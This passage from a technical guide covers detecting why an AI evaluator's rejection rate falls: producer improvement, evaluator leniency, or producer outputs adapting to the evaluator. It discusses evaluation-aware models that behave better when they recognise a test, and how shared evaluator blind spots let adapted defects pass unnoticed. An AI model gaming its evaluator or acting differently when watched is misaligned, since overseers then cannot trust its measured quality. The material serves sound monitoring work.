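Another test compares the producer with a version that was never trained or tuned on the evaluator's verdicts. The team sends each version a random share of the same work. If the evaluator has become more lenient, the rejection rate falls for both. If it has fallen only for the tuned version, that version's outputs have either improved or adapted to the evaluator, and the team can use labels or a reference evaluator to tell which. Because both versions receive tasks from the same pool in the same week, a change in the task mix does not affect the comparison.

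*Vibe Patenting* (2026) used a small version of this design for AI-drafted patents on nine inventions. One system revised its drafts using the AI judge's report, and another revised its drafts without seeing the report. The judge's score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the report and to 6.33 without it. Revision alone therefore accounts for 0.90 of the 1.28-point gain, and access to the report for the other 0.38. For a system that reasoned at greater length, the final scores were 7.18 with the report and 6.73 without it.

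The drafts may have gained the extra 0.38 points by responding to sound criticism or by adapting to the judge's preferences, and the judge's score can't be used to tell which. *Vibe Patenting* warns that patent professionals would not necessarily see equal gains. Having them compare the two sets of drafts blind would be a more direct test.

The control version needs the same legitimate improvements as the main one, such as a better underlying model or better source documents. Otherwise, those improvements could explain the difference between the two. Keeping a second version up to date takes a lot of work, so this test best suits teams that can tune on the evaluator's feedback as a separate step.

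### Producers that recognise a test

All these checks assume that the producer behaves in tests as it does in ordinary work, but some models can tell the two apart. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

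Even occasional recognition of tests can distort a measurement, though recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. A producer that makes defects in 10% of its ordinary work but only 4% of the tests it recognises will have a measured defect rate of 7% if it recognises half the tests. A newer producer with the same two defect rates that recognised 90% of the tests would have a measured rate of 4.6%, although its ordinary work had not improved.

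The safest way to keep the producer from recognising test tasks is to check a random sample of its outputs, chosen after it has finished them. This works as long as the producer can't learn in advance which tasks people will check. Specially written tasks are still useful for rare situations, but they should arrive through the same channels as real ones, with the same tools and level of detail. A team can also compare the defect rate on its test tasks with the rate on similar live tasks that people labelled afterwards. If the producer does much better on the test tasks, either they are easier or it is treating them differently. Either way, they are a poor guide to its ordinary work.

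## Comparing several evaluators when no labels can be had

A team that cannot label any outputs can still run several evaluators on the same outputs and compare their verdicts. Unlike the test with a reference evaluator, the methods below do not assume that any one evaluator is more reliable than the rest.

### What disagreement proves

If one evaluator rejects an output and another passes it, one of them is wrong. Two evaluators that disagree on 48 outputs have therefore made at least 48 mistakes between them, and at least one of them has made 24 or more.

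Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this logic to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm checks whether any possible answer key would let every evaluator meet it, given their verdicts. If no key does, at least one evaluator is below the minimum, whatever the right answers are.

The demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader reads two models' answers and prefers the first, prefers the second or calls a tie. The graders are GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, and they disagree on nine comparisons. There are 351 ways to divide 25 comparisons among the three labels. According to the paper, under none of them could both graders be right more than 50% of the time on every label.

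The method is valid, but the paper's own counts contradict this result. If GPT-4's grades are all correct, the panel is right on 3 of the 4 comparisons where the first answer is better, 10 of the 18 where the second is better, and all 3 ties, so both graders exceed 50% on every label. An answer key with 6, 15 and 4 comparisons under those three labels would allow both graders to be at least two-thirds right on each label, and no key would allow both to do better than that on every label. The alarm should therefore sound only if the user requires more than two-thirds. Corrada-Emmanuel's longer *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) sets the alarm's threshold at 46%, which does not follow from the counts either. Measured against human experts' votes, both graders did fall below 50% on at least one label, though their disagreements alone can't prove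 it. GPT-4 was right on only 14% of ties, and the panel on only 25% of the comparisons where the first answer was better.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) applies the same logic to verdicts with two options, such as reject and pass. Suppose the current evaluator rejects 60 of 1,000 outputs and a second evaluator rejects 108. The team requires each to catch at least 80% of defects and pass at least 98% of sound outputs. The current evaluator can meet the first requirement only if there are at most 75 defects. In that case, the second evaluator must have rejected at least 33 of 925 sound outputs, or 3.6%, which is more than the 2% allowed. The team therefore knows, without any labels, that at least one evaluator falls short. If the team had set the same minimum for both requirements, as Corrada-Emmanuel does, these counts would trigger the alarm only if that minimum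 were above about 95%.

The alarm doesn't show which evaluator is at fault. The current one may be missing defects, or the second may be too strict. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarm to a smoke alarm, which doesn't locate the fire. This alarm also stays silent when the evaluators agree but are wrong, so it can't detect outputs that have adapted in ways that get past them all.

### Estimating error rates from three sets of verdicts

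With three evaluators, a team can estimate the defect rate itself if it makes a stronger assumption, that the evaluators' errors are independent. This means that among defective outputs, whether one evaluator misses a defect has no bearing on whether another does, and the same holds for false rejections of sound outputs. Statisticians call the method latent-class analysis because each output's true class (defective or sound) is hidden.

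*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a version for medical records, where several observers may record the same detail about a patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. The algorithm starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority verdict. It uses those guesses to estimate each observer's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

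Three evaluators can produce eight patterns of verdicts. Because the eight shares add up to 100%, they supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: one defect rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Suppose the current evaluator has become lenient, as in case B, and the team adds two others:

| Current evaluator | Second evaluator | Third evaluator | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
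| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 30 |
| Rejects | Rejects | Passes | 4 |
| Rejects | Passes | Rejects | 8 |
| Rejects | Passes | Passes | 18 |
| Passes | Rejects | Rejects | 43 |
| Passes | Rejects | Passes | 39 |
| Passes | Passes | Rejects | 27 |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | 831 |

The rejection rates, r₁, r₂ and r₃, are 6.0%, 11.6% and 10.8%. If the verdicts were unrelated, the first two evaluators would both reject 0.060 × 0.116, or 0.7%, of outputs. They actually both reject 3.4%. Under the independence assumption, the only reason for this excess is that both tend to reject defective outputs. If d is the defect rate and J₁ and J₂ are the two evaluators' values of Youden's J, the excess is

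**c₁₂ = share that both reject − r₁ × r₂ = d(1 − d) × J₁ × J₂**

The three excesses here are 0.0270 for the current and second evaluators, 0.0315 for the current and third, and 0.0605 for the second and third. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last cancels J₂ and J₃:

**c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = d(1 − d) × J₁² = 0.0141**

The share that all three reject supplies the last equation. Let t be that share minus everything that the separate rates and the pairs account for:

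**t = share that all three reject − r₁r₂r₃ − r₁c₂₃ − r₂c₁₃ − r₃c₁₂ = 0.0190**

**(1 − 2d)² / (d(1 − d)) = t² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = 7.04**

This gives d(1 − d) = 0.0906, so the estimated defect rate is 10.1% (the true rate is 10%) and J₁ is 0.394. The current evaluator's estimated sensitivity is r₁ + (1 − d) × J₁, or 41%, and its estimated false rejection rate is r₁ − d × J₁, or 2.0%. The true figures are 42% and 2%, so the team has identified the lenient evaluator without labels. The team can also calculate that each of the 43 outputs that only the current evaluator passed has about a 98% chance of being defective.

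The equation has a second solution, 89.9%, in which the evaluators mostly reject sound outputs and pass defective ones. The analyst has to rule this solution out. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to AI judges, rules out this kind of solution by choosing the one that agrees better with majority votes.

Two evaluators can be enough if there are two groups of outputs, as Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*. In general, R evaluators need at least R / (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) groups, which is two groups for two evaluators and one group for three. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* applies this rule to tests for a tapeworm. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions for the two-group version: the groups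 must have different defect rates, each evaluator must have the same error rates in both groups, and the evaluators' errors must be independent.

Two kinds of task from the same week are a better choice for the two groups than the outputs from before and after the fall, provided the evaluators judge both kinds equally well. Using the outputs from before and after the fall is circular because it assumes that the evaluator's error rates stayed the same. If the evaluator has become lenient or the outputs have adapted, those rates differ between the groups. The defect rate may also be the same in both, in which case the second group adds no information.

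### What a shared blind spot does to the estimate

In case C, 75 of the 100 defects are of a new kind that the current evaluator almost never catches. Suppose the other two evaluators each catch only about 5% of these. All three then reject the new defects at almost the same rate as sound outputs, so latent-class analysis counts the new defects as sound. The table shows the results if the second and third evaluators otherwise perform as before.

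| Situation | Defect rate: true / estimated | Current evaluator's sensitivity: true / estimated | Third evaluator's false rejections: true / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: lenient evaluator, independent errors | 10% / 10.1% | 42% / 41% | 2% / 1.9% |
| C: all three miss the new defects | 10% / 2.5% | 24% / 80% | 2% / 2.2% |
| C: only the third catches them (90%) | 10% / 2.7% | 24% / 77% | 2% / 8.6% |

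If the evaluators shared a blind spot, the team would conclude that its outputs had improved by three-quarters and that its evaluator was as good as before. Adding one evaluator that catches the new defects hardly helps. The other two outvote it, so the analysis treats most of its correct rejections as false alarms, and the team might even replace it for being too strict.

With three evaluators, the model also fits the data whether or not the independence assumption holds, because it has as many unknowns as the data supply numbers. A fourth evaluator gives 15 numbers and nine unknowns, so some kinds of dependence can be detected. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that more elaborate models can allow for dependence between tests, but the analyst has to know which tests are dependent. No such model would help if every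 evaluator missed the new defects, because the verdicts would then contain no trace of them.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The assumption that evaluators make errors independently is a poor one for language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which studied 130 models,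 reports that mistakes grow more similar as capabilities increase.

More recent work measures this for panels of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

**k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)**

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, where independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one question in the whole set. When they gave a unanimous verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

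Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with a narrow human majority isn't necessarily wrong. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli also ran the Dawid–Skene algorithm on the verdicts. It was right on 70.7% of the questions, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, although it beat the majority by 0.8 points on another dataset.

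The strongest models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between different Gemini models.

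The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. A weaker evaluator may therefore add more independent evidence than a second strong one, though it won't necessarily improve decisions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding eight models to the three frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.4 to 3.8 but lowered majority-vote accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger panel was more accurate.

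Voting doesn't solve the problem in other subjects either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. None of these studies measured how often evaluators miss the same defects in live work, where the correlation could be lower or higher. It seems more likely to be higher if the producer has been selected for outputs that pass one language model.

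### Reading agreement over time

Even when two evaluators' errors are correlated, it is a warning if they disagree more often while rejections fall. They would normally agree more, because both pass nearly everything. If each rejected 11.6% of outputs at random, they would agree on 79% of them, and at 6.0% they would agree on 89%.

Suppose a second evaluator, which has not changed, catches 90% of familiar defects and wrongly rejects 2% of sound outputs. If its errors on each kind of output are independent of the current evaluator's, the comparison gives these figures per 1,000 outputs:

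| Case | All disagreements | Current evaluator passes, second rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79 | 35 |
| A: better outputs | 64 | 23 |
| B: more lenient evaluator | 92 | 70 |
| C: adaptation, second evaluator catches 90% of new defects | 123 | 86 |
| C: adaptation, second evaluator catches 5% of new defects | 66 | 25 |

The last column is more useful than the total. A lenient evaluator makes fewer false rejections, which removes some disagreements and partly offsets the new ones in the total. In case B, total disagreements rise by only 16%, but the number of outputs that only the second evaluator rejects doubles. These are also the outputs to read first if a few hours of human time become available.

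Falling or steady disagreement is much weaker evidence, because a blind spot the evaluators share hides adaptation, as it does with a reference evaluator. Evaluators can also change together, for example when the provider updates a model they all run on. If two evaluators start with the baseline error rates and both become as lenient as in case B, their disagreements fall from 101 to 84 per 1,000 while each passes 58 defects. A team should record the model and version behind every evaluator, and keep at least one evaluator whose version it controls.

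Low measured correlation between judges does not by itself show that they fail independently. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure confined to a group of judges by reversing the reference labels on up to 20% of the items. They chose items where judges biased towards one answer position had strongly supported the wrong response. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the ten judges appeared to be worth 6.0 independent votes instead of 3.4, even though the majority's decisions had become less reliable.

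### Complaints, reverted changes and incidents

Events outside the evaluation system can reveal defects that every evaluator missed, because they don't depend on any model's judgment.

| Signal | What it can confirm | Usual lag | Why its absence proves little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A user noticed a problem with a particular output | Hours to weeks | Most users may not notice the fault, or not bother to report it |
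| Reverted change | Someone judged the change worth undoing | Days to months | People often repair a fault with a new change, or leave it in place |
| Incident | A defect caused real harm | Weeks to years | Many defects need rare conditions before they do damage |

Each signal needs checking before it counts as evidence of a defect. A user may complain about a correct answer, and a developer may revert a sound change because plans changed. If someone confirms the defect and traces it to an output that the evaluator passed, then the evaluator definitely missed it. A cluster of similar misses that never occurred before the rejection rate fell would point to adaptation.

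The number of confirmed misses is a poor guide to how many others there are. If users report one missed defect in 20, there is a 5% chance that none of the 58 missed in case B leads to a complaint. If they report one in 100, that chance rises to 56%, and it is 47% for the 76 missed defects in case C and 95% for the five in case A. At that lower reporting rate, a month without complaints would be only weak evidence that outputs had improved. Adaptation may also lower the reporting rate, because wording that satisfies an evaluator may satisfy a hurried user too.

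Recent work looks better than it is because some of its reverts haven't happened yet. Suppose every change that will eventually be reverted has a constant daily chance of being reverted, and half of these reverts happen within 60 days. Only 29% will happen within 30 days, so a team that compares last month's changes with last year's will see about 70% fewer reverts even if quality is the same. To avoid this, the team can compare batches at the same age, counting only the reverts within 30 days of each change and dividing by the number of outputs that passed. This delays the comparison by a month and misses faults that take longer to appear.

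## Combining the tests when more than one cause is at work

There is no agreed order in which to run these tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that best practices are still immature. The barriers it lists include the difficulty of detecting drift, a shortage of trustworthy labels, and the lack of baselines and thresholds for triggering a review. It doesn't propose a way to detect drift, and the drift it discusses is in the deployed system and its data. AI judges come up mainly when workshop participants ask how to divide work between them and human annotators.

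### An order of work

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests, and to run each test before any others that depend on its result.

1. Check how the dashboard counts rejections, whether the task mix has changed, and what the change log shows. This may take only an hour or two, and a wrong denominator would spoil every later comparison.
2. Chart the rate. The chart shows whether there is anything to explain and roughly when the change began, so the team can look up that date in the log.
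3. Re-score the anchor set. This needs no new labels, and the team can't interpret the evaluator's current verdicts until it knows whether the evaluator has changed.
4. Label a random sample of current outputs, mostly ones that passed. This may take days of people's time, but no other step measures directly how many defects get through.
5. Run a reference evaluator on stored outputs from before and after the fall. By this stage the team has examples of missed defects to try it on. If the reference evaluator catches 20 of 24 missed defects, its verdicts on thousands of unlabelled outputs are worth having. If it catches two, they reveal little about that kind of defect.

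A team whose missed defects could injure someone should start labelling on the first day and run the other steps alongside.

When a team finds one cause, it should check whether that cause is large enough to explain the whole fall before it stops looking. Even if an edit to the evaluator's instructions coincides with the fall and the anchors confirm its effect, the edit may account for only part of the fall.

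### Reading the results together

The table lists patterns that the last three steps can produce after rejections have fallen.

| Anchor set | Defects among passed outputs | Reference evaluator on current outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts | Fewer | Fewer rejections | Better outputs |
| Fewer rejections | More, of familiar kinds | About as many rejections | More lenient evaluator |
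| Same verdicts | More, of a new kind | About as many rejections | Adaptation |
| Fewer rejections | About as many | Fewer rejections | Better outputs and a more lenient evaluator |
| Fewer rejections | More, many of a new kind | About as many rejections | More lenient evaluator and adaptation |
| Same verdicts | About as many | Fewer rejections | Ambiguous: better outputs with some adaptation, or better outputs and a sample too small to show it |
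| Same verdicts | Fewer | About as many rejections | Ambiguous: better outputs and a stricter reference evaluator, or adaptation and more lenient labellers |
| Same verdicts | Not labelled | Fewer rejections | Ambiguous: better outputs, or adaptation that both evaluators miss |

Reading the missed defects can sometimes resolve an ambiguous pattern. Suppose the producer now makes 42 defects per 1,000 outputs, 16 of them of the new kind from case C. An unchanged evaluator would catch 22 of the 42 and wrongly reject 38 sound outputs. It would therefore reject 60 outputs and miss 20 defects, the same as at baseline, but about 15 of the 20 missed defects would be of the new kind.

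### A mixed case

Suppose instead that the producer has improved and the evaluator has become more lenient.

| | Baseline | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 100 | 69 |
| Defects caught | 80 | 41 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 36 | 19 |
| Total rejections | 116 | 60 |
| Defects among passed outputs | 20 of 884 | 28 of 940 |
| Escape rate | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The producer makes 31% fewer defects, but 40% more of them get through. A team that corrected the rejection rate with its old error rates would estimate the defect rate at 2.6%, when the true rate is 6.9%.

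If the team used only anchors, it would find that the evaluator now rejects about 59 of 100 defective anchors, down from 80. It would probably attribute the whole fall to the evaluator and conclude that the producer was no better. But an evaluator this lenient would still reject about 78 of the 1,000 baseline outputs, so its leniency accounts for only 38 of the 56 lost rejections. The anchors can't show whether the other 18 disappeared because the outputs improved or because they adapted.

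If the team labeled only passed outputs, it would find about 9 defects in a sample of 300, compared with 7 at baseline, and would probably conclude that not much had changed. Reliably distinguishing an escape rate of 3.0% from one of 2.3% would take about 8,500 labels from each period.

In a holdout sample that also includes rejected outputs, about 68% of the rejections are justified, which comes to 41 real defects per 1,000 outputs. Adding the 28 defects that passed gives 69, so the producer has improved. The evaluator catches 41 of the 69, or 59%, but the holdout sample alone can't show whether this rate fell because the evaluator changed or because the defects did. The evaluator also catches 59% of the old defects in the anchors, so leniency is enough to explain the drop, and there is no sign of adaptation. If the evaluator still caught 80% of the anchors, the same holdout figures would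 suggest a new kind of defect.

Real samples would not match this closely. With labels on 300 passed outputs and 60 rejected ones, the estimate of 69 defects has a standard error of about 10. If the team measured its baseline the same way, the improvement of 31 has a standard error of about 14, so the evidence for it is fairly good but not overwhelming. The holdout sample alone would be consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 47% to 80%, so most of the evidence about the evaluator comes from the anchors, and a small amount of adaptation could go unnoticed.

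With both sets of results, the team can also estimate what would have happened if the evaluator had not changed. At its old sensitivity, it would have missed about 14 of the 69 defects. The producer's improvement alone would therefore have reduced missed defects from 20 to about 14, but the evaluator became more lenient and missed 28.

### Dividing 500 labels

If the team can collect 500 labels, a reasonable division is 140 for anchors, 300 for current outputs that the evaluator passed and 60 for those it rejected.

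The anchors can come from stored rejections made before the fall. At baseline 69% of rejections are justified, so labeling 140 of them should yield about 97 defective anchors. Finding that many in a random sample would take about 970 labels. In a single test, 97 defective anchors are enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to about 67%. Twice as many would detect a fall to about 71%, which is only a small improvement. The old evaluator has to re-score these anchors to set a fair baseline. If it is no longer available, the team needs anchors chosen without regard to the verdicts. The 43 or so sound anchors are too few to show a change in false rejections.

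Most of the labels go to passed outputs because a sample of them describes only the period it came from, while the team can reuse the same anchors every week. A sample of 300 is enough to distinguish better outputs from leniency or adaptation, and the 60 rejections let the team estimate the overall defect rate.

This division assumes that the team already knows its baseline escape rate. If it doesn't, about half of the 300 passed outputs should come from before the rejection rate fell. Once the team has its anchors, it can use perhaps 50 of the next 500 labels for new anchors and the rest for current outputs. A team whose provider often updates the evaluator without notice should use more of its labels for anchors.

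### Keeping the causes apart in advance

Much of this work is easier if the team plans ahead so that the evaluator and the producer don't change at the same time. The team can pin the evaluator by choosing a specific dated version of the model and fixing its instructions, threshold and settings. Changes in the provider's own software can still affect a pinned evaluator, which is a good reason to keep re-scoring the anchors. Pinning also gives developers and training algorithms a fixed target, which may make adaptation more likely the longer the evaluator stays in place.

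When the team replaces the evaluator, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, with both judging every output but only the old one's verdicts counting. In the mixed case, the old evaluator would reject about 92 of the current outputs and the new one 60. The team would know before the switch that its rejection rate was about to drop by a third for reasons unrelated to the producer. It could also mark the change on the chart and start a new baseline. Running both versions doubles the number of evaluator calls but needs no labels. Labeling the outputs where the two disagree would show whether the new version removes false alarms or misses defects.

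Changing one thing at a time works about as well if the changes are far enough apart. If the improved producer had been introduced while the old evaluator was still in place, rejections would have fallen from 116 to 92 in a week of 1,000 outputs. That drop is less than two and a half standard errors, and a CUSUM set to detect it would take about four weeks to signal. Introducing a new evaluator the following Monday would have hidden the producer's effect. Many teams can't wait a month between releases, but they could keep the old producer on a random tenth of the work, so that the same evaluator judges both producers in the same week.

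### How a holdout wears out

A holdout sample is useful because nobody has used its labels to make a decision. It starts to lose this independence once its results influence one, even if no developer reads the outputs.

Suppose a holdout sample contains 50 defects and the evaluator catches 80% of defects in general. A developer writes ten new versions of the instructions, none better than the original, and keeps whichever catches the most defects in the sample. If the versions make independent mistakes, the winner will catch about 88% of the sample's defects on average by luck, or about 92% if there are 50 versions. On new work, the winner will still catch 80%. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the winner's score would be inflated less, but each additional comparison still inflates it a little more.

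The damage is greater if developers write a rule for each of the ten missed defects, because the evaluator may then catch all 50. The producer's results can also become inflated if developers keep revising the producer until it no longer makes defects on the same tasks.

Rao and colleagues report that a workshop participant asked a related question about how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. A team can measure the effect of such a loop on a holdout sample by labeling a fresh random sample and comparing the evaluator's results on the two. If the evaluator catches 88% of the defects in the old sample and 80% in a fresh one from the same kind of work, and the gap is too large to be chance, the old sample is probably no longer a reliable test of the evaluator.

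Some evidence suggests that wear from reuse can be slow. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to repeated use of the old tests. But the old tests contained at least 10,000 images each, and a holdout sample with 50 defects is much easier to fit by accident.

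The team can avoid most of this loss of reliability by drawing a new sample each period, as recommended earlier. If labels are too scarce for that, it can limit how often anyone checks a sample, record each use, and release only whether a version passed a threshold set in advance. These limits slow the loss but don't stop it, because even a pass or fail result reveals something about the sample.

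### Responding to what the tests find

In the mixed case, the obvious response is to restore the old evaluator, or at least its threshold or instructions. This would halve missed defects, from 28 to 14 per 1,000, but add about 18 false rejections. The team can also run the old evaluator on outputs that the new one has already passed. If the old evaluator rejects everything the new one does, it should flag about 32 more per 1,000, and 14 of these would be real defects. People would still need another way to find the 14 defects that both evaluators miss.

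Adaptation needs a different response, because the old evaluator misses the new defects too. The team has to describe these defects in the evaluator's instructions, add examples to the anchor set and search past outputs for more. It also makes sense to stop tuning the producer on the evaluator's verdicts until the evaluator can detect them, or the producer may make more of them.

If the outputs really have improved, the team may want to check fewer of them. Manufacturers have formal rules for this. The current US standard for inspecting samples of goods, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, descends from a military standard (Vandenbemden, 2026), whose final version was the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). Under that version, an inspector checks a random sample from each lot, or batch of goods, and accepts or rejects the whole lot. Inspection becomes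 stricter if two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass. After ten consecutive lots pass, the inspector may switch to reduced inspection if the samples contained few defects and production is steady, but a single rejected lot ends it.

Skip-lot sampling goes further by accepting some lots without inspecting them. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 2859-3 (2005) reserves this for high-quality products from suppliers with satisfactory quality assurance and effective controls. The final draft of a companion standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), allows it after ten lots that meet its criteria. The inspector then checks two lots in five, chosen at random.

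These rules treat a run of accepted lots as evidence of good quality, which is reasonable only if the inspector can still recognise bad quality. Suppose a team samples 50 outputs from each batch and accepts the batch if the evaluator rejects five or fewer. At the baseline rejection rate of 11.6%, ten batches in a row have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing. At 6.0%, the chance is about 45%, whether the outputs have improved, the evaluator has become lenient or the outputs have adapted. The producer would therefore move to lighter inspection as quickly with a lenient evaluator as with better work.

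The rule is safer if human labels on passed outputs decide whether a batch is good. Suppose the team labels 100 random passed outputs each week and counts the week as good if at most two are defective. The chance of ten good weeks in a row would be about 84% if the outputs had improved, less than 1% at the baseline escape rate, and almost zero under leniency or adaptation. After ten good weeks in a row, the team could label passed outputs in only two weeks out of five, chosen at random so that nobody could prepare for them. If quality later fell, the team would next label outputs after two and a half weeks on average.

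Even with human labels, the rule should apply only while the producer and the evaluator stay the same and the anchor results hold steady. ISO intends its scheme for one producer using one production process, and the Department of Defense standard ends reduced inspection if production becomes irregular. A new release of either system should therefore restart the count of good weeks. The count should also exclude resubmitted outputs, as the military rules ignore resubmitted lots.

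A few good weeks are not enough to relax again after a failure. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, allows strict inspection to end only if five lots in a row pass and the supplier has corrected the cause of the faults. A team that had found a lenient evaluator would likewise need to fix it and confirm the repair on the anchors before counting any more good weeks.
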